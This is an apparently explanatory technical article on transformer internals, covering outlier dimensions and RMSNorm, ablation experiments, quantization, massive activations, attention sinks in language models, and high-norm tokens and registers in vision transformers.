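After division by the RMS, an outlier in a 4096-dimensional residual stream cannot exceed √4096 = 64 in magnitude. Once the outlier dominates the stream, its normalized value is nearly constant, and further growth mainly shrinks the normalized values of the other dimensions.

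The learned gain γ acts after the division, so it can separate an outlier's own size from its shrinking of the other coordinates. A gain near zero mutes the outlier but leaves the other coordinates shrunk, so the outlier would act almost entirely through the scale. A large gain on an ordinary coordinate creates an outlier after normalization without shrinking the others. It therefore matters whether researchers measure outliers before or after normalization. In post-norm models, the amplified value goes back into the residual stream and raises the next scale.

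Setting an outlier to zero before the division removes its content and also enlarges every other entry in the result. In the earlier example of the stream (3, 3, 3, 13), setting the last entry to zero lowers the scale from 7 to 2.6, so the first entry's normalized value rises from 0.43 to 1.15.

### Damage from a few parameters

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha et al., 2021) showed how much a model can depend on these coordinates. The paper mostly studied BERT and its relatives, which are post-norm models that predict hidden words in a sentence. In BERT-base, two coordinates had an unusually large gain and bias in at least half of the layers. Setting these gains and biases to zero in all 12 layers changed only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, but it raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. The same change to two random coordinates raised it to 2.31.

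In RoBERTa, a similar model, the loss rose from 1.99 to 5.23 when they disabled the worst outlier and to 7.85 when they disabled both. (The paper's text gives a nearly fourfold rise for one outlier, but its own table shows that rise for two.)

The outlier coordinates seem to matter because they are large in the same position across many layers. Their size alone doesn't explain the damage from disabling them. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the 24 gain and bias pairs with the largest biases anywhere in BERT-base, the loss rose only to 3.42. Disabling the outliers in the last layer alone also had little effect.

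However, a model can learn to do without its outlier dimensions. Disabling both outliers in a BERT-base model already fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI benchmark) lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 56.2%. When they were disabled before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was only 1.4 percentage points lower than with them enabled.

Dettmers and colleagues found similar damage in models that predict the next token. The 6.7-billion-parameter model had about 150,000 outlier values per 2,048-token sequence, all in six coordinates. Removing such coordinates cut the average weight that attention heads gave to their top token from about 40% to about 20% and raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%. Removing seven random coordinates raised perplexity by about 0.1%.

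### Content or rescaling?

These experiments interfere at different points, so they don't all change the scale:

| Experiment | What it sets to zero | Effect on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Macocco and colleagues | Last-layer values after the final normalization | None |
| Timkey and van Schijndel, last layer of GPT-2 | Gain and bias of the final normalization | None |
| Dettmers and colleagues, attention test | Inputs to the attention projections | None in the normalization just before them |
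| Kovaleva and colleagues, BERT | Gain and bias at the end of each layer | Changes later scales |
| Kovaleva and colleagues, GPT-2 | MLP weights and biases that write to the coordinate | Changes later scales |

The first three therefore measure something close to a frozen-scale effect. In pre-norm models such as GPT-2, the attention projections take the normalized stream as input, so the drop in attention that Dettmers and colleagues found must come from the missing content. When they measured perplexity, they passed the altered values through the rest of the model, which could also change later normalization scales.

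Kovaleva and colleagues' results mix both effects. In BERT, removing an outlier at the end of one layer lowers the scale that the next normalization divides by, which enlarges the other coordinates. In GPT-2 large, disabling one coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six raised perplexity more than 300-fold. Neither result shows how much of the damage comes from rescaling, because none of these studies compared the same change with the scale frozen and with it free to vary. Repeating the BERT test with every scale held at its original value would answer this.

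### A preference for common words

Macocco and colleagues' experiment shows most clearly what outlier content does. They multiply the last-layer values directly by the unembedding to get the logits, so setting an outlier to zero removes exactly its contribution. The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly and how many different tokens it predicted over the 50,000 passages.

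| Model | Outliers | Accuracy | Accuracy without outliers | Different tokens predicted | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
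| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy and widened the range of predictions. Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outliers, Pythia-12B predicted 195 different tokens, most often "the", and was still right 4.7% of the time. Predicting "the" is a sensible default, since "the" and "a" make up 7.5% of the correct answers.

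In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions add about as much to the logits of the words they promote as the other 5,084 combined. When a rarer word fits better, the other dimensions outweigh them. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outliers' contributions nearly cancel out, so extreme values alone don't guarantee an effect. Stable-12B's predictions, by contrast, became less varied without the outliers.

This preference resembles the output bias that Kobayashi and colleagues found in GPT-2. A coordinate with nearly the same value after every normalization adds nearly the same pattern to the logits each time, so it could substitute for an output bias in a model that uses RMSNorm and has no such bias. In Pythia-12B, which uses LayerNorm, part of the effect may be an actual bias, because Macocco and colleagues trace outlier values partly to large gains and biases in the final normalization.

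Setting outlier dimensions to zero can't show whether they do more than supply a constant. Mean ablation could, because it removes only their variation, and many outliers do vary with the frequency of the word that the model predicts.

Older evidence suggests the opposite. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, disabled outliers in BERT and RoBERTa and found that the models then predicted common words more often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in the kind of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the discrepancy. The result could also depend on where the outliers are disabled. Puccetti and colleagues changed every layer, and a model whose earlier layers no longer work properly might predict common words by default.

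Puccetti and colleagues found that the sizes of two outliers in BERT-base at a token's position correlated with the token's frequency in the training data. The correlation was strongest in the early layers for one outlier and in the middle layers for the other. With the outliers disabled, attention heads in layer 10 no longer concentrated on separator tokens and punctuation. This may be why disabling outliers in all layers does more harm than disabling them only in the last layer.

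### Similarity measures and quantization

Cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two tokens' vectors are, involves the same division as RMSNorm. With a gain of 1,

cos(u, v) = RMSNorm(u) · RMSNorm(v) / d

An outlier coordinate shared by two vectors can dominate their cosine similarity. In the last layer of the language model XLNet, Timkey and van Schijndel found one coordinate with an average value of 180, while the others had a standard deviation of 0.77. Two otherwise unrelated vectors with 180 in that coordinate would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. In the two layers before the last, one coordinate accounted for over 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens.

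Outlier dimensions can also determine which tokens have similar representations. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from the representations in layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities between tokens explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones.

Yet removing the dominant coordinates from the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predictions. This is possible because cosine similarity weights every coordinate equally, while a model can give a large coordinate a small weight. The result is compatible with the damage that Kovaleva and colleagues found, because Timkey and van Schijndel changed only one layer at a time, and only among the last four.

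As a remedy, they recommend standardizing each coordinate by subtracting its average over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. The similarities then matched human judgements of word similarity better in almost every layer.

Outliers also interfere with quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory. A simple 8-bit method takes the largest absolute value, M, and divides the range from −M to M into 254 equal steps. If M is 60, each step is 0.47 wide, so the method rounds ordinary values between −3.5 and 3.5 to only 15 levels. Giving each token its own range doesn't help much, because an outlier dimension is large on nearly every token.

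Dettmers and colleagues found that the simple method raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08. Their own method keeps the outlier coordinates, at most seven in this model, in 16-bit precision and the rest in 8-bit. It brought perplexity back to 12.45.

### Normalization, Adam or word frequency?

Kovaleva and colleagues found outliers in the gains and biases of LayerNorm, which made these parameters seem a likely cause of outlier dimensions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked why large values line up with single coordinates. If we rotate the residual stream and adjust the matrices that read from and write to it, a transformer computes the same function, apart from small effects of LayerNorm. A large feature should therefore point in an arbitrary direction and spread over many coordinates.

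They considered three possible causes and tested the first two in models with 200 million parameters:

- **LayerNorm.** They stopped subtracting the mean and replaced the separate gains with a single number, which makes normalization independent of the choice of coordinates. The outliers remained and, if anything, became more extreme.
- **Limited numerical precision.** They rotated a trained model's weights, and its loss barely changed. Models trained with fixed rotations between the layers and the stream also did as well as the original.
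- **The optimizer.** Adam, the usual training algorithm, changes each weight w_i by −η m_i / (√v_i + ε), where m_i is a running average of its gradient and v_i a running average of the squared gradient. Because every weight has its own divisor, the result depends on the choice of coordinates.

The rotation experiments also showed where the alignment arises. With one rotation shared by all layers, the outliers vanished from the stream's coordinates but reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. Elhage and colleagues suspect that Adam causes the alignment because they had ruled out the alternatives, but they don't claim to have proved it. In a later test on a 12-million-parameter model, replacing Adam with plain gradient descent removed the alignment.

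These results explain why a large component of the activation vector aligns with a single coordinate, but not why it is large. Normalization shrinks the other components by the same amount whether the large one lies along one coordinate or is spread across a thousand. Normalization could therefore encourage large components, while Adam aligns them with coordinates.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, provide evidence for a role of both. They take the root mean square r_j of each coordinate over many tokens and compute

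Kurt = mean(r_j⁴) / (mean(r_j²))²

This is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and d when one holds everything. If the average squared value is 1, their derivation leads to

n² d · Kurt + Σ_{i≠j} (XᵀX)²_{ij} = Σ_{α,β} (x_α · x_β)²

where X holds the vectors x_α of n tokens as rows. The right side is large when tokens have similar vectors, and rotating the stream doesn't change it. Rotation does change how much of the total goes into Kurt, so similarity between tokens makes strong outliers possible, and the choice of coordinates determines how visible they are.

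He and colleagues found outliers with LayerNorm, with RMSNorm and with a version that had no learned gain, which had the highest kurtosis. Outliers therefore don't require large gains. But when they replaced the usual normalization layers with other ways of keeping training stable, kurtosis fell sharply. At 1.2 billion parameters, kurtosis peaked at around 20 with the new design, and perplexity was 13.9 with either design. The new design still normalized the attention heads' queries and keys.

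The size of the reduction is less certain. He and colleagues report that, with ordinary normalization, kurtosis in a model with 768 coordinates rose more than four orders of magnitude above its initial value. By their formula, it can't rise more than 768-fold, so the figure may refer to the excess above 1. Kurtosis also doesn't distinguish outlier dimensions from massive activations. If a coordinate is 1,000 on one of 512 tokens and zero on the rest, its root mean square is still about 44.

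He and colleagues also found fewer outliers with SOAP, an optimizer that adapts its steps along combinations of weights instead of treating each weight separately. In a 125-million-parameter model with the usual design, trained with Adam, 8-bit quantization raised perplexity from 16.00 to 63.4. With their new design and SOAP together, it raised perplexity only from 14.71 to 14.87.

Puccetti and colleagues suggest that uneven word frequencies are another cause. They trained three versions of a small BERT model on differently prepared text. When they replaced many common words with rare ones, disabling any one outlier lowered accuracy on MNLI by at most 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 points in the version trained on ordinary text. But the altered text also made the model worse overall, and they trained each version only once. In the third version, they made separator tokens about ten times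 rarer, and disabling the main outlier lowered accuracy by 31.8 points. This result is evidence against the idea that very frequent separators make a model depend on outliers.

Word frequency also can't explain the two outlier dimensions found in a vision transformer, which reads image patches instead of words. Disabling both lowered its accuracy on a 100-category image test from 92.5% to 84.9%, while disabling two random dimensions lowered it by 0.1 percentage points.

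## How do massive activations let an attention head do nothing?

The few tokens with massive activations nearly always include the first token. They often become attention sinks, which receive most of the attention of many heads. The usual explanation is that attending to a sink adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so a head can attend to one when it has nothing useful to copy. Normalization helps keep the sink's contribution small, but heads need such a token because softmax makes their attention weights sum to 1.

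### Weights that must sum to one

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest, so the head adds a large update to the residual stream after an apostrophe and little otherwise.

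This arrangement is useful because softmax prevents a head from giving every token a weight of zero. If the head spread its weight evenly instead, it would add the average of all the value vectors to the residual stream, mixing in information from the whole text.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, one of which is the sink, and the other 99 each have a score of 0. The sink needs a score of about 7.5 to receive 95% of the weight. If one of the other tokens matches the query with a score of 12, it receives 99% of the weight and the sink receives 1%. The sink's score therefore sets a threshold that a match has to exceed. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the sink would need a score of about 11.3 to receive 95%.

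*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) shows how much models depend on sinks. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and keeping only the most recent ones is a simple way to save memory. On a book of 65,000 tokens, this raised Llama-2-13B's perplexity to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens as well as the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Perplexity was still only 5.60 when line breaks replaced those four tokens, so their position matters much more than their meaning.

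Deleting a sink is harmful because softmax redistributes its attention weight to the remaining tokens. If the sink had 95% of the weight, every other weight becomes 20 times as large, and a head that had almost no output now writes at full strength. The damage varies a lot between models: removing the initial tokens raised MPT-7B's perplexity from 15 to 460, but Falcon-7B's only from 12 to 18.

Sinks are very common. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average across 64-token texts. By this measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B have one. Even Pythia-14M, with 14 million parameters, has some.

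### How an early layer creates the spike

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, two coordinates reach about 2,600 and 1,500 on the first token, while the median is 0.2. The same coordinates also have massive activations on the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them, while in Mixtral-8x7B, words such as "and" and "of" can have them too. None of the outlier dimensions identified in the two LLaMA2 models contained a massive activation.

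Massive activations can become too large for the hardware's number format. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how activations in Gemma 3 exceeded the maximum of a common 16-bit format, about 65,500, and turned into infinities. These large values came from the normalization that Gemma 3 applies to each layer's output. This step multiplies by a learned gain, so its outputs can still be large if the gain is large.

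In most models a single early MLP layer writes the spike. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how in Llama 2 7B. Each neuron in its MLP layers computes Swish(g · x)(u · x), where x is the normalized stream. For the inputs that cause spikes, Swish returns its input almost unchanged, so the neuron multiplies two linear readings of x. The output in a spike coordinate is then approximately

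λ (t · x)² = λ d cos² θ

Here the unit vector t is the trigger direction, θ is the angle between t and x, and λ is a large constant set by the weights. Normalization fixes the length of x at √d, so only its direction matters. For a randomly oriented x, cos² θ is about 1/d. With d = 4,096 coordinates, an input that points exactly along t gets about 4,096 times the output of a typical one.

All the spike coordinates have nearly the same trigger direction, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether the spike appears. The two descriptions are consistent if the trigger direction lies mostly along that coordinate.

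The first token points along the trigger direction because it can attend only to itself, which makes its attention output the same linear function of its own stream in every text. In seven Llama and Qwen models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary token in the first position, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of them spiked. Full stops and line breaks can spike in the same way, because in early heads they attend mostly to themselves.

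An experiment by Gu and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave models one token repeated many times. Every position then attends only to copies of the same token, so in LLaMA models every position has the same residual stream as the first, including its massive activations. Attention spreads across all positions, and the share of heads with a sink on the first token falls from 92% to zero in LLaMA2-7B.

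The sink can form at positions other than the first. When Gu and colleagues trained small models on texts that always had the same token in second or third place, the sink moved to that token.

### What normalization does to the spike

Suppose a token's stream has 4,096 coordinates, of which two are at 1,500 and the rest are near 1. Its root mean square is

s = √((2 × 1,500² + 4,094) / 4,096) ≈ 33

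Dividing by s turns each of the two spikes into about 45 and every other entry into about 0.03. The table gives the results for other spike sizes. Its last column is the cosine similarity between two tokens that share the spikes but are otherwise unrelated.

| Size of the two spikes | Scale s | Spikes after division | Other coordinates after division | Similarity of two such tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
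| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 1,500 | 33 | 45 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| 15,000 | 331 | 45 | 0.003 | 0.99999 |

When a massive activation reaches 1,500, the token's original content makes up less than 0.1% of the vector's squared length, so attention heads receive nearly the same input whatever the token was. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found this in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors of tokens with massive activations pointed in different directions before the MLP layer that creates those activations and in nearly the same direction after it. Sun, Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with both RMSNorm and LayerNorm.

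Heads compute their keys and values from this input. Let c be the token's other coordinates before division, and let K and V be a head's key and value matrices with the normalization gain folded in. The token's key and value are then roughly

k ≈ 45 (k₁ + k₂) + 0.03 K c

v ≈ 45 (v₁ + v₂) + 0.03 V c

where k₁ and k₂ are the columns of K that read the two spike coordinates, and v₁ and v₂ are the same columns of V. Normalization makes the terms with c small. For the token to be a harmless sink, k₁ + k₂ must also point towards the head's queries and v₁ + v₂ must be short. Normalization can't arrange this, so it has to come from the trained weights.

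Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's residual stream vector was much longer than those of the other tokens, but its keys and values were much shorter. Its key still gets high attention scores because of its angle to the queries. For example, a head with 128 dimensions divides its scores by √128 ≈ 11.3. If the query has length 20, a key of length 8 with a cosine of 0.7 to the query scores 9.9, while a key of length 20 with a cosine of −0.05 scores −1.8. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues likewise found slightly positive scores for the spike tokens and mostly negative ones for the others.

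The spike makes a sink available to all heads in the later layers, but not all of them use it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in heads without a sink, the queries are no closer to the first token's key than to other keys. They also found far fewer sinks in models they trained with very small heads, which have fewer dimensions for separating the first token's key from the others.

The spike stays in the residual stream until late layers write nearly the same values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the MLP in layer 7 writes the spike and the MLPs in layers 35 and 36 remove it.

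If the spike remained, the final normalization would shrink everything else in the first token's stream, and the model could hardly predict the second token. The removal doesn't have to be exact, because an error of 1% would leave 15 in each of the example's two coordinates and raise the scale by only 5%. The spike is also in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output, at least in the LLaMA2 models that Cancedda studied.

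### Removing the spikes

In two LLaMA2 models, Sun, Chen and colleagues either set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear or replaced them there with their averages over 100 texts. The rest of the network ran as usual. The table shows accuracy averaged over five question-answering and reasoning tasks.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy |
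|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The models therefore depend on the presence of the massive activations, but the exact values carry no information about the text.

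Setting the spikes to zero also lowers the scale, as with outlier dimensions. The first token loses the part of its key that attracts queries, and its original content becomes 33 times as large in the example above. The experiment can't show which of these changes causes the damage.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested whether sinks depend on spikes. In LLaMA3 8B, they deleted only what the first layer's MLP writes to the first token. The share of heads with a sink on that token fell from 85–100% to zero. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, where spikes build up in several stages, each deletion removed only part of the effect.

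So a trained model's sinks can depend entirely on its spikes. But training can also produce sinks without large spikes, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in models trained with certain other forms of normalization.

Larger spikes don't produce more sinks either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and changed one setting at a time:

| Training | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
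|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Twice as much text | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

The first three rows fit the earlier calculation, in which spikes of 1,500 and 15,000 gave the heads nearly the same input.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude from the last row that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction by letting a head ignore distant tokens. I am not convinced, because they measured sinks on texts of 64 tokens. The model in the last row was never trained to predict anything within the first 1,000 positions, so its heads may behave unusually there and still use sinks at later positions. Measuring attention from positions beyond 1,024 would show whether they do.

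### A constant bias or nothing at all?

Sun, Chen and colleagues describe the sink as a way to add a bias rather than a way to do nothing. They split the attention output in LLaMA2-7B into the part from the spike tokens and the part from all other tokens. The spike tokens' part was nearly the same at every position and in different texts, so they conclude that the model uses it as a constant vector that attention adds to the residual stream.

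The two views differ only in the length of the sink's value vector v. If a head gives the sink a weight a, the sink contributes a times v. When v is close to zero, the head does nothing. When v is longer, the head has a default output, which disappears when the head finds a match and a drops from 0.95 to 0.01. This default differs from an ordinary bias, which is always present. Setting the spikes to their average can't distinguish the two views, because it leaves v almost unchanged.

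Gu and colleagues provide evidence that heads can use a sink whose value is zero. They trained models with about 60 million parameters in which each head had an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18% to zero, while 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key. The massive activations disappeared, and the loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 without the extra key.

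They then fixed the extra value at a vector of length 1, 5 or 20 instead of zero. The share of heads using the extra key as a sink fell to 70%, 44% and 1.5%, respectively. At length 20, the sink returned to the first token in 26% of heads. Heads therefore stop using a sink that adds a large, arbitrary vector to their output. The result shows that heads don't need a default output, but it doesn't rule one out, because a vector the model learned for itself might still be useful.

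The learned key seems to matter more than the value. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with an extra key and value in each head. Massive activations disappeared when both were learned but remained when both were fixed at zero. A key of zero gets a score of zero from every query, so a head can give that key more attention only by lowering all its other scores.

Some heads may use the sink to produce a default output, while others use it to do nothing. To find out, we could set the sink's value vector to zero in one head at a time without changing the attention weights. If the loss stayed the same, that head's sink would be a way to do nothing.

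### Protection against over-mixing

An idle head may be useful because attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes their residual streams alike. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing and argue that attention sinks slow it down.

There is a proven upper limit on how much a change in one token can affect another token's final residual stream. The limit multiplies the attention weights along each path through the layers from one token to the other, then adds up these products. If a head gives 95% of its weight to the sink, only 5% is left for the paths between other tokens.

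One test of whether the attention sink limits mixing between tokens changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread. Removing the special token that marks the beginning of the text made the change affect the other tokens much more, and also made attention more even. But Gemma 7B had learned to use that token as its sink, so removing it gives the model an unfamiliar input. The test therefore shows that the sink limits mixing in this model, but not that a model trained without sinks would mix too much.

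The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report that about 80% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B have strong sinks, though elsewhere the paper gives almost 80% as the first token's share of attention in a typical prompt, not the share of heads. Other evidence is weaker. Of the five model families that Gu and colleagues compared, only Pythia had clearly more sinks in its larger models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found sinks in 42% of heads when they trained on up to 256 tokens at a time, and in 46% when the limit was 1,024 or 4,096. But they measured sinks on only 64 tokens, which could hide a difference that appears only in longer texts.

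Heads that use sinks to do nothing may lower the loss by preventing over-mixing. A simpler explanation is that a head specialized for apostrophes has nothing useful to add when there isn't one, and both could be true.

### Compression in the middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect spikes to another pattern, the compression valley. They arrange the streams of all tokens in a text as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values. In the middle layers, one singular value is much larger than the rest, so the rows lie mostly along a single direction. They see this as a phase of compressed processing, between early layers that mix information across tokens and late layers that refine the prediction.

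They prove that a spike must have this effect. If M is the squared length of the first token's stream and R is the total squared length of the others, the largest singular value σ₁ satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. Take the token with two spikes of 1,500 and 99 ordinary tokens whose coordinates are near 1. Even with α = 0, at least 92% of the total squared length lies along one direction. With 999 ordinary tokens, the guaranteed share is only 52%.

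This explains the valley but also makes it less interesting. The measure falls because one token's vector is very long, and the other 99 could be as varied as before. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that αR was small compared with M in the middle layers, so the first token accounts for most of the effect. Deleting the spike in LLaMA3 8B removed the valley, but we would expect that from the theorem whether or not the model uses compression for anything. Computing the measure without the first token would show whether the others are compressed too.

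Spikes also correlate more strongly with the valley than with sinks. From layer to layer, changes in the first token's length had an average correlation of −0.9 with the entropy of the singular values, but only 0.58 with the share of heads that have sinks.

### Which part depends on normalization?

A head needs a sink because softmax makes its attention weights sum to one. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters without this constraint, neither sinks nor massive activations appeared.

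An attention sink can form without a massive activation, even in an ordinary model. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is in the first layer, before any MLP has written to the residual stream, so its sink must rely on the first token's embedding. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that some models also have sinks that differ fundamentally from the one on the first token.

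The spike alone makes spike tokens point the same way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues write that normalization collapses different tokens into a nearly constant vector, but RMSNorm's division doesn't change a vector's direction, so the similarities in the last column of the spike table are the same before and after it.

The division shrinks the token's original content to 3% of its strength. Without it, that content would remain at full strength in the other 4,094 coordinates, and a value matrix that ignored the two spike coordinates would still read all of it. The head would then copy the first word of the text whenever it had nothing to do.

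This differs from how an entropy neuron uses normalization, because a spike makes one token's scale so large that the exact value no longer matters.

Nobody seems to have tested whether heads need normalization to shrink the first token's other coordinates. A test could leave the normalized spikes at 45 and multiply those coordinates by 33 before they reach the heads. The keys would change only a little, so most sinks should remain. If the loss still rose, the model would depend on normalization to hide the token's content; otherwise, the spike would be useful mainly because it gives the heads a constant key.

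## Why do vision transformers produce high-norm tokens?

In vision transformers, a few tokens also have very long vectors and receive much of the attention, as the first token does in a language model. These high-norm tokens are mostly patches of plain background, such as sky. One explanation is that the model stores information about the whole image in them. Another, with stronger evidence, is that they are attention sinks.

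A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and uses a learned matrix to turn each patch's pixels into a vector. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 16 × 16 = 256 patch tokens. The model adds information about each patch's position and usually includes a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. The layers work much as they do in a language model, except that every token can attend to every other, so no patch has the special position of a text's first token.

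Researchers often plot how much the class token attends to each patch, because in some models this map outlines the main object. High-norm tokens receive so much of the attention that the object becomes hard to see in the map.

### Where and when they appear

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found high-norm tokens in DINOv2, which learns from images without labels; OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions; and DeiT-III, which learns from labelled images. They found none in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, or in a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. They suggest the masked autoencoder has none because its training loss covers only individual patches, and so doesn't require the model to combine information from the whole image.

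Darcet and colleagues chose a norm of 150 by hand as the cutoff for high-norm tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, most patch vectors had a final norm below 100, but 2.37% were above the cutoff, or about six patches in an image of 256. These tokens began to stand out around layer 15, and they appeared only after the first third of training. Of the six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them. They occurred mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

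In other model families, size alone doesn't determine whether high-norm tokens appear. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and also found these tokens in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP. The base version of OpenCLIP had at least as many as the much larger "huge" version.

They also found that some patches in DINOv2-L attract a lot of attention without having a high final norm, and concluded that attracting attention and having a high norm are distinct phenomena. This conclusion may depend on where they measured the norm. Attention in the last layer uses the residual stream from before that layer, but they measured norms after it. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that the largest patch norm in DINOv2-L drops in the last layer, so the patches may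 have had high norms when they attracted the attention.

### Less about the patch, more about the image

To see what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models, called probes, to predict various properties from a single token of the largest DINOv2 model:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
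| Patch pixels (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| ImageNet category (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm tokens contain less information about their own patch and more about the whole image than other tokens do. A patch's pixels are harder to reconstruct from a high-norm token, which is surprising because plain background should, if anything, be easier to reconstruct. Darcet and colleagues propose that the model recognizes redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information.

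The advantage on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, varies between studies. It was only 3 percentage points here, but Baxevanakis and colleagues measured 18 points in a DINOv2 model of the same size. In DINOv2-L, Jiang and colleagues measured an advantage of 11 points over a patch from the centre of the image.

High-norm tokens don't always contain more global information than ordinary tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues also tested PVT-b2, a model that reduces the image's resolution in stages. Probes on its high-norm tokens predicted the ImageNet category less accurately than probes on ordinary tokens (63.5% against 69.3%), but they predicted the tokens' positions perfectly. Predicting position may have been easy if these tokens always appear in the same place.

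### Adding registers

If the model needs somewhere to store global information, extra tokens could serve this purpose instead of background patches. Darcet and colleagues therefore trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with extra tokens called registers. Each register starts as a learned vector that contains nothing from the image, and the model discards it at the output.

With registers, the patch tokens no longer had extreme norms in any of the three models. In DINOv2, the registers had the extreme norms instead, and one register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the attention maps. The main experiments used four registers, which increased computation by less than 2%.

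The registers also held the global information that had been in the high-norm patches. In one comparison, a probe identified aircraft types from a register with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in a model without registers. The ordinary patches contained about as much local information as they did without registers.

Adding registers most clearly improved the results of LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch vectors. With DINOv2, LOST correctly located an object in 55.4% of images from one collection, up from 35.3% without registers. The score rose from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III but fell slightly with OpenCLIP.

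Other gains from registers are small. Darcet and colleagues measured a gain of 1.3 points for DINOv2 on ADE20k, a test of dividing images into labelled regions. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) found no such gain, with DINOv2-L scoring 45.7 without registers and 45.6 with four. Registers therefore seem most useful for methods that rely on smooth maps of patch vectors.

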